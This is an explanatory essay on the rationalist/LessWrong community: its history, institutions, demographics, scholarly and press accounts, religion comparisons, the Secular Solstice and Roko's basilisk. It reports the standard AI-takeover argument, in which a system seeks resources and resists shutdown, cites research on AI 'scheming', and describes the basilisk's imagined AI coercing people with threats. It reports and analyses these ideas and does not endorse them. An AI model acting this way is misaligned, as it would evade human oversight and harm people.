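# The Rationalist Community as a Subculture, and Whether Its Reasoning Is a Way of Coping with Anxiety

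## What the rationalist community is and where it came from

The rationalist community is a movement that formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members study the predictable mistakes that human minds make, practise methods for correcting them, and apply those methods to large questions, above all what advanced artificial intelligence will do to humanity. The movement has a close-knit social scene in Berkeley, California, and around San Francisco Bay, where some members share houses. Most of the movement's activity still happens in writing, though. In the community's own 2024 survey, about two thirds of respondents said they did not go to meetups.

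The name "rationalist" can mislead because philosophers use "rationalism" for the view of Descartes and Leibniz that reason can reach important truths without experience. The community's blogs teach nearly the opposite. *Rationalist Movement*, a reference entry written mostly in 2017 by two members, Deku-shrub and Bloom, records that the community prefers the word "rationality" to "rationalism", and the more modest label "aspiring rationalist" to "rationalist".

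### What members mean by rationality

The word "rationality" covers two aims. Epistemic rationality means holding true beliefs, with no more confidence in each than the evidence supports. Instrumental rationality means acting so as to reach one's goals, whatever they are. The two usually help each other, since a person with a wrong picture of the world tends to choose actions that fail. But a false belief can sometimes serve the goals of the person who holds it. For example, a patient who overestimates the chance of recovery may sleep better.

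The model for the first aim is Bayes' theorem, a result in probability theory that determines how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose 2% of people have an illness, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, 20 are ill, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who are well, 49 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises a person's chance of being ill from 2% to 18 in 67, or about 27%, though many people would guess 90%. A second positive result would raise it to about 87%, if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Members rarely do this arithmetic in daily life, but they take from it the habit of stating beliefs as probabilities and asking how much more likely the evidence would be if a belief were true than if it were false.

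### From a mailing list to LessWrong

The movement's founder, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was interested in superintelligent machines before he began to teach reasoning. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. SL4, his mailing list on superintelligent AI, existential risk and related subjects, carried its first message in February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded that July. According to a history page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky tried to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, failed, and largely left the list to work on AI safety directly. When that work went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required, until there was a culture that could sustain itself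 and he could return to AI safety. Yudkowsky thus taught reasoning to serve a goal he already had, but any account of why people join has to allow that later readers may have become interested in reasoning first.

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog led by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), placed it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the founders. Overcoming Bias' *About* describes the theme as bringing beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence, wishful thinking, and believing that one has already corrected for the others. The blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky recalls publishing there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, with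 about a quarter of a million page views a month.

In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved from Overcoming Bias to a new sister site, LessWrong, and his old posts became its first content. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. On LessWrong, anyone who registered could post and comment, which helped turn the audience into a community.

The posts Yudkowsky brought with him are the movement's founding text. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the neighbouring effective altruism movement, they are called the Sequences because he arranged them in thematic collections to be read in a set order. MIRI published them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Their central image compares a belief to a map and the world to the territory, which does not change to fit the map. Much of their advice follows from this image. A belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences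 and rule out others, because a belief that fits every outcome is no use for predicting what will happen. Confusion is a sign that one of the reader's beliefs is false, so readers should learn to notice it before they explain it away. Someone who settles on a conclusion and then looks for arguments to support it learns nothing from them about whether it is true, however good they are, because the search would have found some either way. Other parts cover evolution, quantum physics, the ways words confuse thought, and how a mind with none of humanity's evolutionary history might work.

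Saying that rationalists hold their beliefs for comfort is a serious charge by these standards. Most members know the standards well. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and only about 10% had never looked at them.

Many readers came to LessWrong through a fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry has been raised by an Oxford professor and arrives at the school of magic determined to study magic by experiment. The plot relies on the same lessons as the Sequences, and the chapters pointed readers to LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 users, a quarter had found the site through the novel. In 2024, nearly ten years after the last chapter, the novel was still the largest single source, accounting for 22% of respondents. Among the few respondents who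 had joined within the past year, it came a close second to links from Scott Alexander's blogs.

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that name, had been one of LessWrong's most popular contributors. In 2013 he started Slate Star Codex, a blog of long essays on subjects including medicine, statistics and politics, and it drew much of the community's attention away from LessWrong. Yudkowsky had by then moved on to fiction, other leading writers had left, and LessWrong declined. Habryka, the programmer who later rebuilt the site, says it was basically dead by 2016, with outdated software, no dedicated moderators and about a quarter of its peak activity. Deku-shrub and Bloom describe Alexander as arguably the most influential figure left in those years, and say most of the conversation happened on his blog. In January 2021 he replaced Slate Star Codex with a newsletter, Astral Codex Ten,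 which he still writes.

Oliver Habryka began rebuilding LessWrong in 2017, and the new version opened in 2018 alongside a companion site for technical work on AI safety. LessWrong's operators counted about 4.2 million users in 2025, the site's busiest year to that point, and much of what users now read there is about AI.

### The institutions

MIRI, in Berkeley, researches how to keep advanced AI safe. Its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put their case to a general audience in the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

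The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs multi-day workshops that teach reasoning as a practical skill. In one exercise, goal-factoring, participants list everything they want from an activity and look for better ways to get each item. CFAR's ideas have reached many more people than its workshops have. Only 18 respondents to the 2024 survey, about 7%, had attended a full workshop.

Lightcone Infrastructure is the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. The site's team took that name in 2021 and, according to the EA Forum, broadened its scope to other projects for the community and the future of humanity. Since 2023 it has also run Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. According to LessWrong, Lighthaven's regular guests include MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and the conferences Manifest and LessOnline, the second of which is a festival for bloggers and their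 readers. According to *LessOnline ticket sales are live*, the organisers scheduled the third LessOnline for June 2026, with tickets at 550 dollars before a price increase.

### The argument about AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part matters to people who use the term because they count the future as part of the stakes. Lightcone Infrastructure writes that the future could span "billions of flourishing galaxies" and that humanity might not survive the century.

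Those who expect AI to bring about such a loss argue roughly as follows. Humans control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, and nothing suggests that the human brain is the upper limit. Companies are trying to build machines that reason better than people in every field, including AI design. Such machines could help to build still better ones, so the step from human level to far beyond it might be short. A highly intelligent machine would not necessarily share human values, since a mind can pursue almost any goal with skill. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a capable system would have reason to seek both even if it had no hostility towards people. Developers also do not know how to give a system a goal of their choosing. They train it until its behaviour looks right, but many different goals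 could produce that behaviour in training. The first system strong enough to take control may therefore have goals that leave no room for people, and nobody would get the chance to correct them.

Each step has critics, some of them inside the movement. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the two founding bloggers disagree about how fast the change would be. "Foom" is their word for a sudden runaway gain in one machine's abilities. Yudkowsky thinks it likely, while Hanson expects growth spread over many firms and many years. Their long-standing disagreement shows that someone can share the movement's methods and its interest in AI without sharing Yudkowsky's forecast.

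Members often express their view of AI risk as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is informal. Some speakers count only extinction, others include a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date, so two people who state the same number may mean different things. Leslie (2025), writing from outside the community in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, describes many rationalists as people who think a species-ending disaster may be near and who see themselves as working inside the industry to prevent it. That description fits many of them, but not all. Asked in 2024 whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, 24% of respondents said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no.

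### Neighbours and disputed borders

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, whether by giving to charities, choosing careers or setting priorities among causes. The movement took its name in 2011 and grew partly on LessWrong. It differs from the rationalist community mainly in that it starts from the question of how to help others rather than how to think. In the 2024 survey, 26% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists, 31% did so in part, and 43% did not.

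Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. Several founders of Overcoming Bias were transhumanists, and the community is still sympathetic to the idea, though members seldom act on it. Only 5% of respondents in 2024 had signed up for cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and 30% did not want it at all. Postrationalists are former rationalists, or people who have drifted away, who came to see the community as dogmatic and too neglectful of the parts of life that are hard to measure. They are often called TPOT, for "this part of Twitter". Small groups have also formed at the edge of the community and broken with it in anger, including the violent Zizians.

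People disagree about how far these distinctions hold. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat rationalism, effective altruism, transhumanism and several related outlooks as one bundle of ideas, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. Members tend to draw finer distinctions, but they have trouble with them too. Deku-shrub and Bloom reproduce Alexander's 2016 attempt to say what sets the community apart. He ruled out an interest in being rational because plenty of people outside the community have one, transhumanism because many rationalists are not transhumanists and many transhumanists are not rationalists, and Bayesian statistics because nearly everyone accepts that it is useful for some things. He settled on calling the community a tribe that began with some existing differences, "found a rallying flag, and then developed a culture". People who share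 few of the community's positions but like its parties and blog posts are called "rationalist-adjacent".

Alexander's answer fits the way survey respondents describe themselves. In 2024, 45% of respondents to LessWrong's own survey said they were members of the LessWrong community, 42% said "sorta", and 12% said no.

### Who the members are

LessWrong's *Surveys* lists results going back to May 2009. The largest survey, in 2016, had 3,083 respondents and still appears in descriptions of the community, but it describes the membership of ten years ago, when the site was close to collapse. The 2024 survey, whose results came out in March 2025, had only 279 respondents, down from 558 the year before. Its organiser, who writes as Screwtape, attributed the drop partly to weaker publicity. Such a small group of volunteers overrepresents the most committed users. Of the respondents, 27% had written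 a post that reached LessWrong's front page, and Screwtape did not believe this was true of users in general.

Subject to that caution, the respondents were mostly young, male and technical. Their mean age was 32, and half were between 25 and 37. About 92% gave their sex at birth as male. By gender, 81% were cisgender men, 7% were cisgender women, and 5% were transgender women. Just under half lived in the United States, and 58% worked or studied in computing, including AI. The largest political groups were liberals (36%) and libertarians (28%), while 5% were conservatives. One in five preferred polyamorous relationships, and 22% had been to a Secular Solstice, the community's midwinter gathering.

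Alexander's readers are a much larger sample, but many of them would not call themselves rationalists. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 people. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) compares their answers with a standard survey of the American public and finds that Alexander's readers are younger and far more often male. Screwtape had an AI model write much of the analysis and told readers to be suspicious of it, but the finding on the sex ratio matches Screwtape's own impression that four out of five or nine out of ten people at meetups are men.

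In the 2024 survey, about 64% of respondents were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual, 13% were atheists who did, and 11% were agnostics. Lukewarm and committed theists together made up 9%. But 63% of respondents described the family they were raised in as theist.

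## The view that it is a subculture with its own way of producing knowledge

A subculture is a group within a larger society whose members share habits, tastes and words that most outsiders lack, and who earn one another's respect by using them well. Alexander meant something similar when he called the rationalists a tribe with a rallying flag. Some scholars add that this tribe produces knowledge. Its members publish research, make forecasts, advise governments and have their own ways of deciding whose work to trust. On this account, the way rationalists recruit, publish, hire and live together explains much of what they believe about AI, and an observer need not treat those beliefs as a faith or a symptom of anxiety.

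### The academic accounts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this view. As a graduate student at Berkeley, lead author Shazeda Ahmed had noticed the same close group of people at events about AI. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed a large sum from his cryptocurrency business to effective altruism and to work on the long-term future. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what this money would do for a group that was already tight-knit and well placed.

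She and her co-authors asked how the "AI safety epistemic community" develops and sustains itself. They define an epistemic community as one whose members share clear values and methods of producing knowledge. The related term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that they settle what counts as a result in very different ways. The term is not a criticism, since every science has an epistemic culture, and the important difference between such cultures is how well they catch their members' mistakes.

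The community in the paper extends beyond the one around LessWrong to include effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and existential risk researchers. But it leaves out the many rationalists who do not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community, so the findings fit people who work on AI risk, or hope to, much better than people who read rationalist blogs for essays on medicine.

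Ahmed and colleagues examine four areas of the community's work: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined student who wants to use her computer science degree ethically. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career in AI risk. She builds language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Then she realises that the community that guided her main decisions is also shaping how companies, universities and politicians think about AI.

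Their main finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The forum that publishes research also attracts recruits, who may then produce more of it. Members take jobs across companies, universities and policy organisations, so the ideas keep an audience whatever happens to any one institution. Hendrix recalls Senator Chuck Schumer going round the room at one of his AI forums and asking participants for their p(doom), a piece of the community's slang that had spread this way.

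Bankman-Fried's business went bankrupt in late 2022, and his grant fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the whole community broke up within a year, but the community grew. This suggests that it did not depend on his money to stay together. The growth is a poor test of the social explanation, though, because other large donors stayed and the release of ChatGPT that autumn gave the public its own reasons to think about AI.

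Later research casts some doubt on the idea of a single merged community. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, combines a study of safety experiments with maps of who works with whom and an analysis of job advertisements. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments trade skills and money, and where people with mixed credentials connect institutions that would otherwise stay apart. The two accounts may differ because the field has grown. Ahmed's team began studying it when it was small, and many people whom LessWrong did not influence have since entered it.

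*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers to measure the divide between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Researchers in each group mostly co-author papers with one another, and the links between the groups are fragile. Since this is true of both groups, it shouldn't be counted against the safety researchers alone.

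### What reporters saw

Forums and papers record what members write, but journalists are the main sources on what they are like in person. The first book about the community was Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), reissued as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021). Chivers, a British science writer, wanted to explain why members fear an AI catastrophe and why they might be right or wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Book Review* that Chivers relied on in-person conversations with many of the community's notable figures, in the Bay Area and elsewhere, and on its huge written output. Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. *Book review* on LessWrong, by someone who had been mostly an insider since 2012, calls the book a sympathetic portrayal by a "quasi-outsider".

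In June 2020, Alexander took Slate Star Codex offline because a New York Times reporter planned to print his real surname, and many of his readers supported him. In a New Yorker article the next month, Gideon Lewis-Kraus treated the dispute as part of a wider conflict between Silicon Valley and the press.

For *Rational Magic* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis about people who drift away from the community, Tara Isabella Burton interviewed former insiders. She also drew on a large rationalist meetup, which included a talk on Tarot, and a Secular Solstice that she had attended in 2018. She argues that the early optimism that clever people with the right mental tools could save the world was giving way to an openness to ritual, intuition and the spiritual. Tyler Alterman, once a director at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had screened possible friends for whether they would make good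 allies in work on existential risk. He compared his time at the Centre to a vitamin deficiency. Burton shows convincingly what such people felt they had missed, but interviews with people who left cannot show how common the feeling is among those who stay.

More recently, the writer Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for a podcast, has reported on Silicon Valley's AI circles by going to parties and conferences and holding off-the-record conversations. She calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She writes about the people building AI, only some of whom are rationalists.

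### How the subculture keeps itself going

The imagined student first meets the community through its vocabulary. A good term can make a mistake easier to catch. A "crony belief", for example, is one that people keep because it benefits them socially, and someone who knows the phrase can quickly raise the suspicion that a belief is of this kind. "Pica", the medical term for a compulsion to eat dirt or other things that are not food, came to mean being drawn to something odd because of a real but unmet need. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former employee of the Center for Applied Rationality, told Burton that the next step was to ask what the hunger was really for.

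The same vocabulary makes it harder for rationalists to understand outsiders. Rationalists prize "decoupling", which means judging a claim apart from its context and from the people and ideas associated with it. Chivers discussed decoupling on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022), along with the ways journalists and rationalist writers misunderstand each other. If a reporter asks who gains from an idea, a committed decoupler may think the reporter is changing the subject. Sometimes that is true, but who gains is part of the evidence when deciding whose research to believe.

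Members also share a reading list. Someone who has read the Sequences can join an argument without having the terms explained first, and can tell another member which known error they seem to be making. The reading is also a social activity. M-A Chronicle, a school newspaper, reported on a weekly club at Lighthaven that discusses the Sequences and other LessWrong writing, and whose set text for 28 October 2025 was a guide to rationalist interior decorating.

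A shared reading list also spreads shared errors, and readers can pick up its conclusions before they understand the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by an insider, warns that people skim the texts for a reading group and leave convinced of something they could not defend. Some notice that they are confused and adopt the conclusion anyway. By going against the Sequences' advice about confusion, these readers adopt the community's opinions without learning its method.

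Readers on LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a writer's karma, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. Voting filters out a lot of rubbish with almost no effort. On comments, readers can also vote separately on quality and on agreement, which lets them reward a good argument for a view they reject. But users gain heavier votes by writing things that existing readers like, so the system tends to keep favoring the same kinds of writing.

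The AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work, is even harder to join. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, explains that new members must win "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in AI alignment is not enough. An established professor would therefore have to build a new reputation among strangers, and may well decide not to.

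Some members live together. Housemates can carry on an argument for months, and people admit mistakes more easily to those they trust. But disagreeing is riskier when the other person is also a landlord, a partner or a likely employer. *The Seeker's Game* draws on interviews in Berkeley in February 2023, in which effective altruists were asked which topics social pressure made it hard to think about, and when they had struggled to voice an opinion. These were good questions, but they invited complaints, and fewer than ten people gave formal interviews. Most rationalists do not live this way or even go to meetups. Shared housing still matters because the people at the centre, who run organisations and hire, are more likely to live in it.

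Jobs and grants are the strongest ties within that centre. Transformer reports that between January 2024 and late 2025, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave more than 205 million dollars to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, came from AI companies, and METR also hired former staff of funders and recruiters with ties to effective altruism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing applicants for a new team, explained such overlaps by saying that he could simply message someone he knew, whereas a stranger from the internet needed vetting.

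The network also funded work that nobody else wanted. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Without committed donors, the field would probably have stayed tiny until companies needed it. But a network built to recruit can end up recruiting for its own sake. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, notes that recruiting is tempting because a newcomer who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact, but if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* similarly warns against steering novices into important jobs before they have learned to trust their own judgement about why those jobs matter.

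Urgency speeds this up, because people who expect AI to overtake humanity within a few years have little patience for slow checks by strangers. The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe the community as sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing. That is too strong, because although members do pass alarm to one another, AI does move faster than academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere.

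### The charge of insularity

Critics conclude that the community mistakes agreement among friends for evidence. In the earlier medical example of Bayes' theorem, the second positive result was strong evidence only because the two tests made their errors independently. A second test that always repeated the first one's mistakes would have added nothing. The agreement of fifty researchers who learned the case for AI risk from the same essays and live on grants from the same few donors falls between these extremes, so it is weaker evidence than fifty independent judgements. The researchers may still be right, but an outsider should assess their arguments rather than count how many of them agree.

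Critics have also made this charge about particular research. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", the secret pursuit by an AI system of goals its makers did not intend. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that the field could repeat the mistakes of research fifty years ago on whether apes can learn language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what they saw. It notes that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, do not engage with the established conferences and so keep rediscovering known methods.

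One reply from members is that academic peer review is worse than it sounds, because reviewers in computer science are overworked and unpaid and some hand the job to a chatbot, while LessWrong offers detailed discussion within days. This is a fair defence of fast publication but a weak defence of review by friends, since a paper can be posted online immediately and still be sent to a hostile reviewer later. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

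They also point out that the community publishes attacks on itself, and the record supports them. Krueger made his criticisms on LessWrong. *Against EA community received wisdom* appeared on the effective altruists' own forum, although it describes a "rot" in the movement and doubts that the forum is much use for finding the truth. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* makes that unflattering point to the readers it concerns. Private opinion varies as well. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, to give their own views without deferring to others and to name the community's big mistakes. The standard story of an AI takeover was the most common account of the danger, but there was more dissent than an outsider might expect.

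The community even pays for criticism. In 2022, the effective altruists ran a prize contest for critiques of their own movement. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson announced a 2026 competition for which the Future of Life Foundation set aside about 200,000 dollars. It rewards ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases, so it is a prize for better reasoning in general rather than for criticism. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the ways the community passes on its ideas. A contest can draw criticism and pass on ideas at the same time, because it attracts people who would never have written for free, while its sponsor still chooses the question and the judges.

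Members also score their forecasts. This is the most promising of the replies, because outcomes do not depend on who is friends with whom. But scoring works only for questions that will be answered soon, and the forecast that matters most to the community, that AI will end human control, cannot be scored in time to help.

The community gets plenty of criticism from its own members but much less checking from independent outsiders. A small pilot study offers limited support for this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. The pilot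 also has no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, where independent replication may be just as scarce, and it covers the whole alignment field, much of which has no tie to LessWrong. Even so, candour combined with little outside testing is what one would expect from a community whose members read one another's work closely.

### How good the evidence is

Fieldwork, in which a researcher spends months among people and records what they do as well as what they say, makes up the smallest part of the writing on the community. Chivers's book, which Burton calls an ethnography, is journalism. Ahmed and colleagues describe their study as an "initial landscape" for others to build on. The anthropologist Beth Singler has done ethnographic work on hopes and fears about AI, a subject that only partly overlaps with the study of the community.

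The paper by Ahmed's team also went through an unusual review. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that reviewers elsewhere had found many of the issue's papers too negative or too general, and that the editors had wanted a more "supportive" process. Those reviewers may have been protecting their field, as the editors believe, but critics of the Alignment Forum object to the same practice of like-minded people reviewing one another. The paper's description of how the community recruits and publishes is well supported by public pages, where readers can easily check it. Its suggestion that the community hides its connections needs more support. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a link to effective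 altruism, but she did not say how often.

Journalists have the opposite difficulty, because they depend on people who will talk to them. Chivers met prominent members, while Burton met disillusioned ones. After the New York Times finally published its article in 2021, Alexander's *Statement on New York Times Article* called it negative and gave his side. Such episodes do not make members more willing to speak to reporters. Writers with better access tend to have closer ties to the community. Ozy Brennan, who wrote Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, could interview people who distrust outsiders because Brennan already knew many of them. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker whose influence it describes. Its willingness to criticise that network counts in its favour, but readers cannot tell what it might have left out.

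All of these sources lean towards people in Berkeley and San Francisco, although many members live outside the United States. They also lean towards people who write, lead or leave. They contain little about the quiet majority who read at home, and almost nothing about people who studied the argument about AI, found it weak and lost interest. Without evidence from these two groups, it is hard to tell whether the reading lists, votes and shared houses change anyone's mind or mainly bring together people who were already inclined to agree.

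## The view that the movement works like a religion with a prophet

Some observers think "subculture" is too mild a word for the rationalists. They see a movement with a founder, a set of texts that members study together, a midwinter service, and a story in which a being far more powerful than people will soon save the world or end it. Most members are atheists and would presumably reject the comparison to a religion, but a few have deliberately built something that has the form of one.

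Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology at Villanova University, summarized the argument in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025): "Religion is text and story and ritual." Cade Metz, who wrote the article, found all three in Berkeley, where the text is the Sequences, the story is about AI, and the ritual is the Secular Solstice. Metz called Lighthaven a temple and described its statues, roses and stained glass. The decor is weak evidence that the movement works like a religion, since the place was a bed-and-breakfast for decades before the rationalists bought it.

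Metz's interview with Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, is stronger evidence. She discovered the movement at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and spent a summer at Lighthaven in 2024. She remembered a locked door with a sign for Yudkowsky's office, and told Metz that "all of this feels mythic". In her view, the movement attracts outsiders, such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion and finds an accepting community among the novel's readers. For someone like that, the movement provides some of what a church would. Most survey respondents came from theist families, which fits the idea that the movement replaces religion, although plenty of people leave their parents' religion and join nothing.

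### The Secular Solstice

Ritual is the part of the movement that members most readily compare to religion. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had moved from Catholicism to humanism, held the first Secular Solstice in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment, by the light of oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that Arnold wanted a tradition to suit his new view of the world. The longest night of the year gives people an occasion to face their fears together, or in his words to "challenge the Abyss to a staring contest and win". He once hoped that atheists and sceptics in general would take up the holiday, but mostly rationalists did. They now hold it in several American states, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Russia.

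*Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* (2025), a list of that year's events, describes the usual order of a solstice event as light, then darkness, then light again. The opening light stands for human achievement, from caves to civilisation. Metz wrote that the 2024 Bay Area event opened with a song in praise of technology. Ozy Brennan, the master of ceremonies, then warned that humanity might well fail against nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, and that everyone would die if it did.

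On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a music venue in Berkeley for a Solstice with a live band and a choir of 28. Organisers handed out strings of battery-powered lights in the lobby. Arnold had not planned a Solstice for years, but he hosted this one because AI was moving so fast. He thought it could be the last, and he had warned people beforehand that it would treat human extinction as real and close. The audience began by singing Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" and then "Bring the Light", one of the songs that Arnold and others have written for the holiday. Between songs there were speeches, including one by a speaker who had had a dead friend frozen in the hope of later revival. The chandeliers gradually dimmed as the programme grew sadder, until Arnold sat in the dark at the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

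After that speech and a song called "The Last Lifeboat", the mood became defiant and the lights slowly came back. About two hours in, Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of nuclear war. Miles said that if the AI comes, it should find people working, teaching, singing, playing with their children and calling their elected representatives. Several members then spoke about living in a world that may be doomed. The evening ended with "Five Thousand Years", in which people who have left the Earth wave goodbye to a dying sun.

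One LessWrong user described the Solstice as the most church-like event they had seen outside a church, and Arnold has called himself a "village priest". But attendees did not have to share a creed. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir, finds the evening sacred "in a way" and told Royster that she is less pessimistic than Arnold. In feedback collected by the organisers, a small minority said they had felt alienated or annoyed, while others had found the evening healing. Arnold decided that pessimism about AI should not be the main theme in future because it would not be healthy. Yudkowsky, the supposed prophet, did not lead any of the event. He stood up from his seat as one of several speakers and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". Most survey respondents had never been to a Solstice.

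### An apocalypse without a promise

Scholars of religion were writing about the story before most journalists had heard of LessWrong. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the American scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by AI and robotics enthusiasts, above all Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same pattern in both. The world is a struggle, between good and evil in the old texts and between intelligence and the limits of the body in the new ones. The writer feels out of place in this world and expects a transformation that will soon replace it with a better one, where the saved will live in perfected bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies are machines or computer simulations into which people will copy their minds. Geraci also thought these promises had a practical use in winning attention and money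 for research.

The comparison has since grown into a small field of study. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson present papers including a reading of AI through St Paul and a theologian's response to the idea of mind uploading.

Geraci's pattern fits the young Yudkowsky well. He began as an enthusiast for superhuman intelligence, and rationalists still talk of billions of flourishing galaxies. The pattern fits the present argument about AI less well. A Jewish or Christian apocalypse comes with a promise of rescue, because God has already settled how the story ends and the faithful need only hold out until then. In Yudkowsky's account the outcome is not settled, and if things go as he expects, the people who saw the danger die along with everyone else. More hopeful members offer only a probability of a good outcome. The story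 has the scale of an apocalypse but no guaranteed rescue, so any comfort it gives believers must come from somewhere else.

The similarity to religious stories about the end of the world also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Warnings about nuclear war in the 1950s described a sudden end to the world too, and they were about weapons that existed.

### Roko's basilisk

Critics who argue that LessWrong reinvented religion usually cite a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted there in July 2010. It grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about rational choice. In the version in Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 dollars and the other player gets nothing. Under the standard theory, each player should defect,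 since defecting pays more whatever the other does.

If the players are identical copies of each other, they will choose alike. The only possible results are then 10 dollars each or 1 dollar each, so cooperating looks wiser. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, in which players who know enough about each other should cooperate for this reason, even though neither player's choice causes the other's.

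Roko applied the idea to two players at different times. A future AI cannot change the past, but people living before it might predict what it will do and act on the prediction. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Such an AI could do more good the earlier it existed, so it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about existential risk and had not given all their spare income to reducing it. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more. If those people had died, the AI could punish simulations of them. The threat would be aimed only at people who had thought of such an AI, because it could not influence anyone else, so reading the post would put the reader in danger. The name comes from the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

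Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI, including the kind Yudkowsky then hoped for. Editors of RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, misread it as an argument in favour of Yudkowsky's programme, and their account was the main public source for years.

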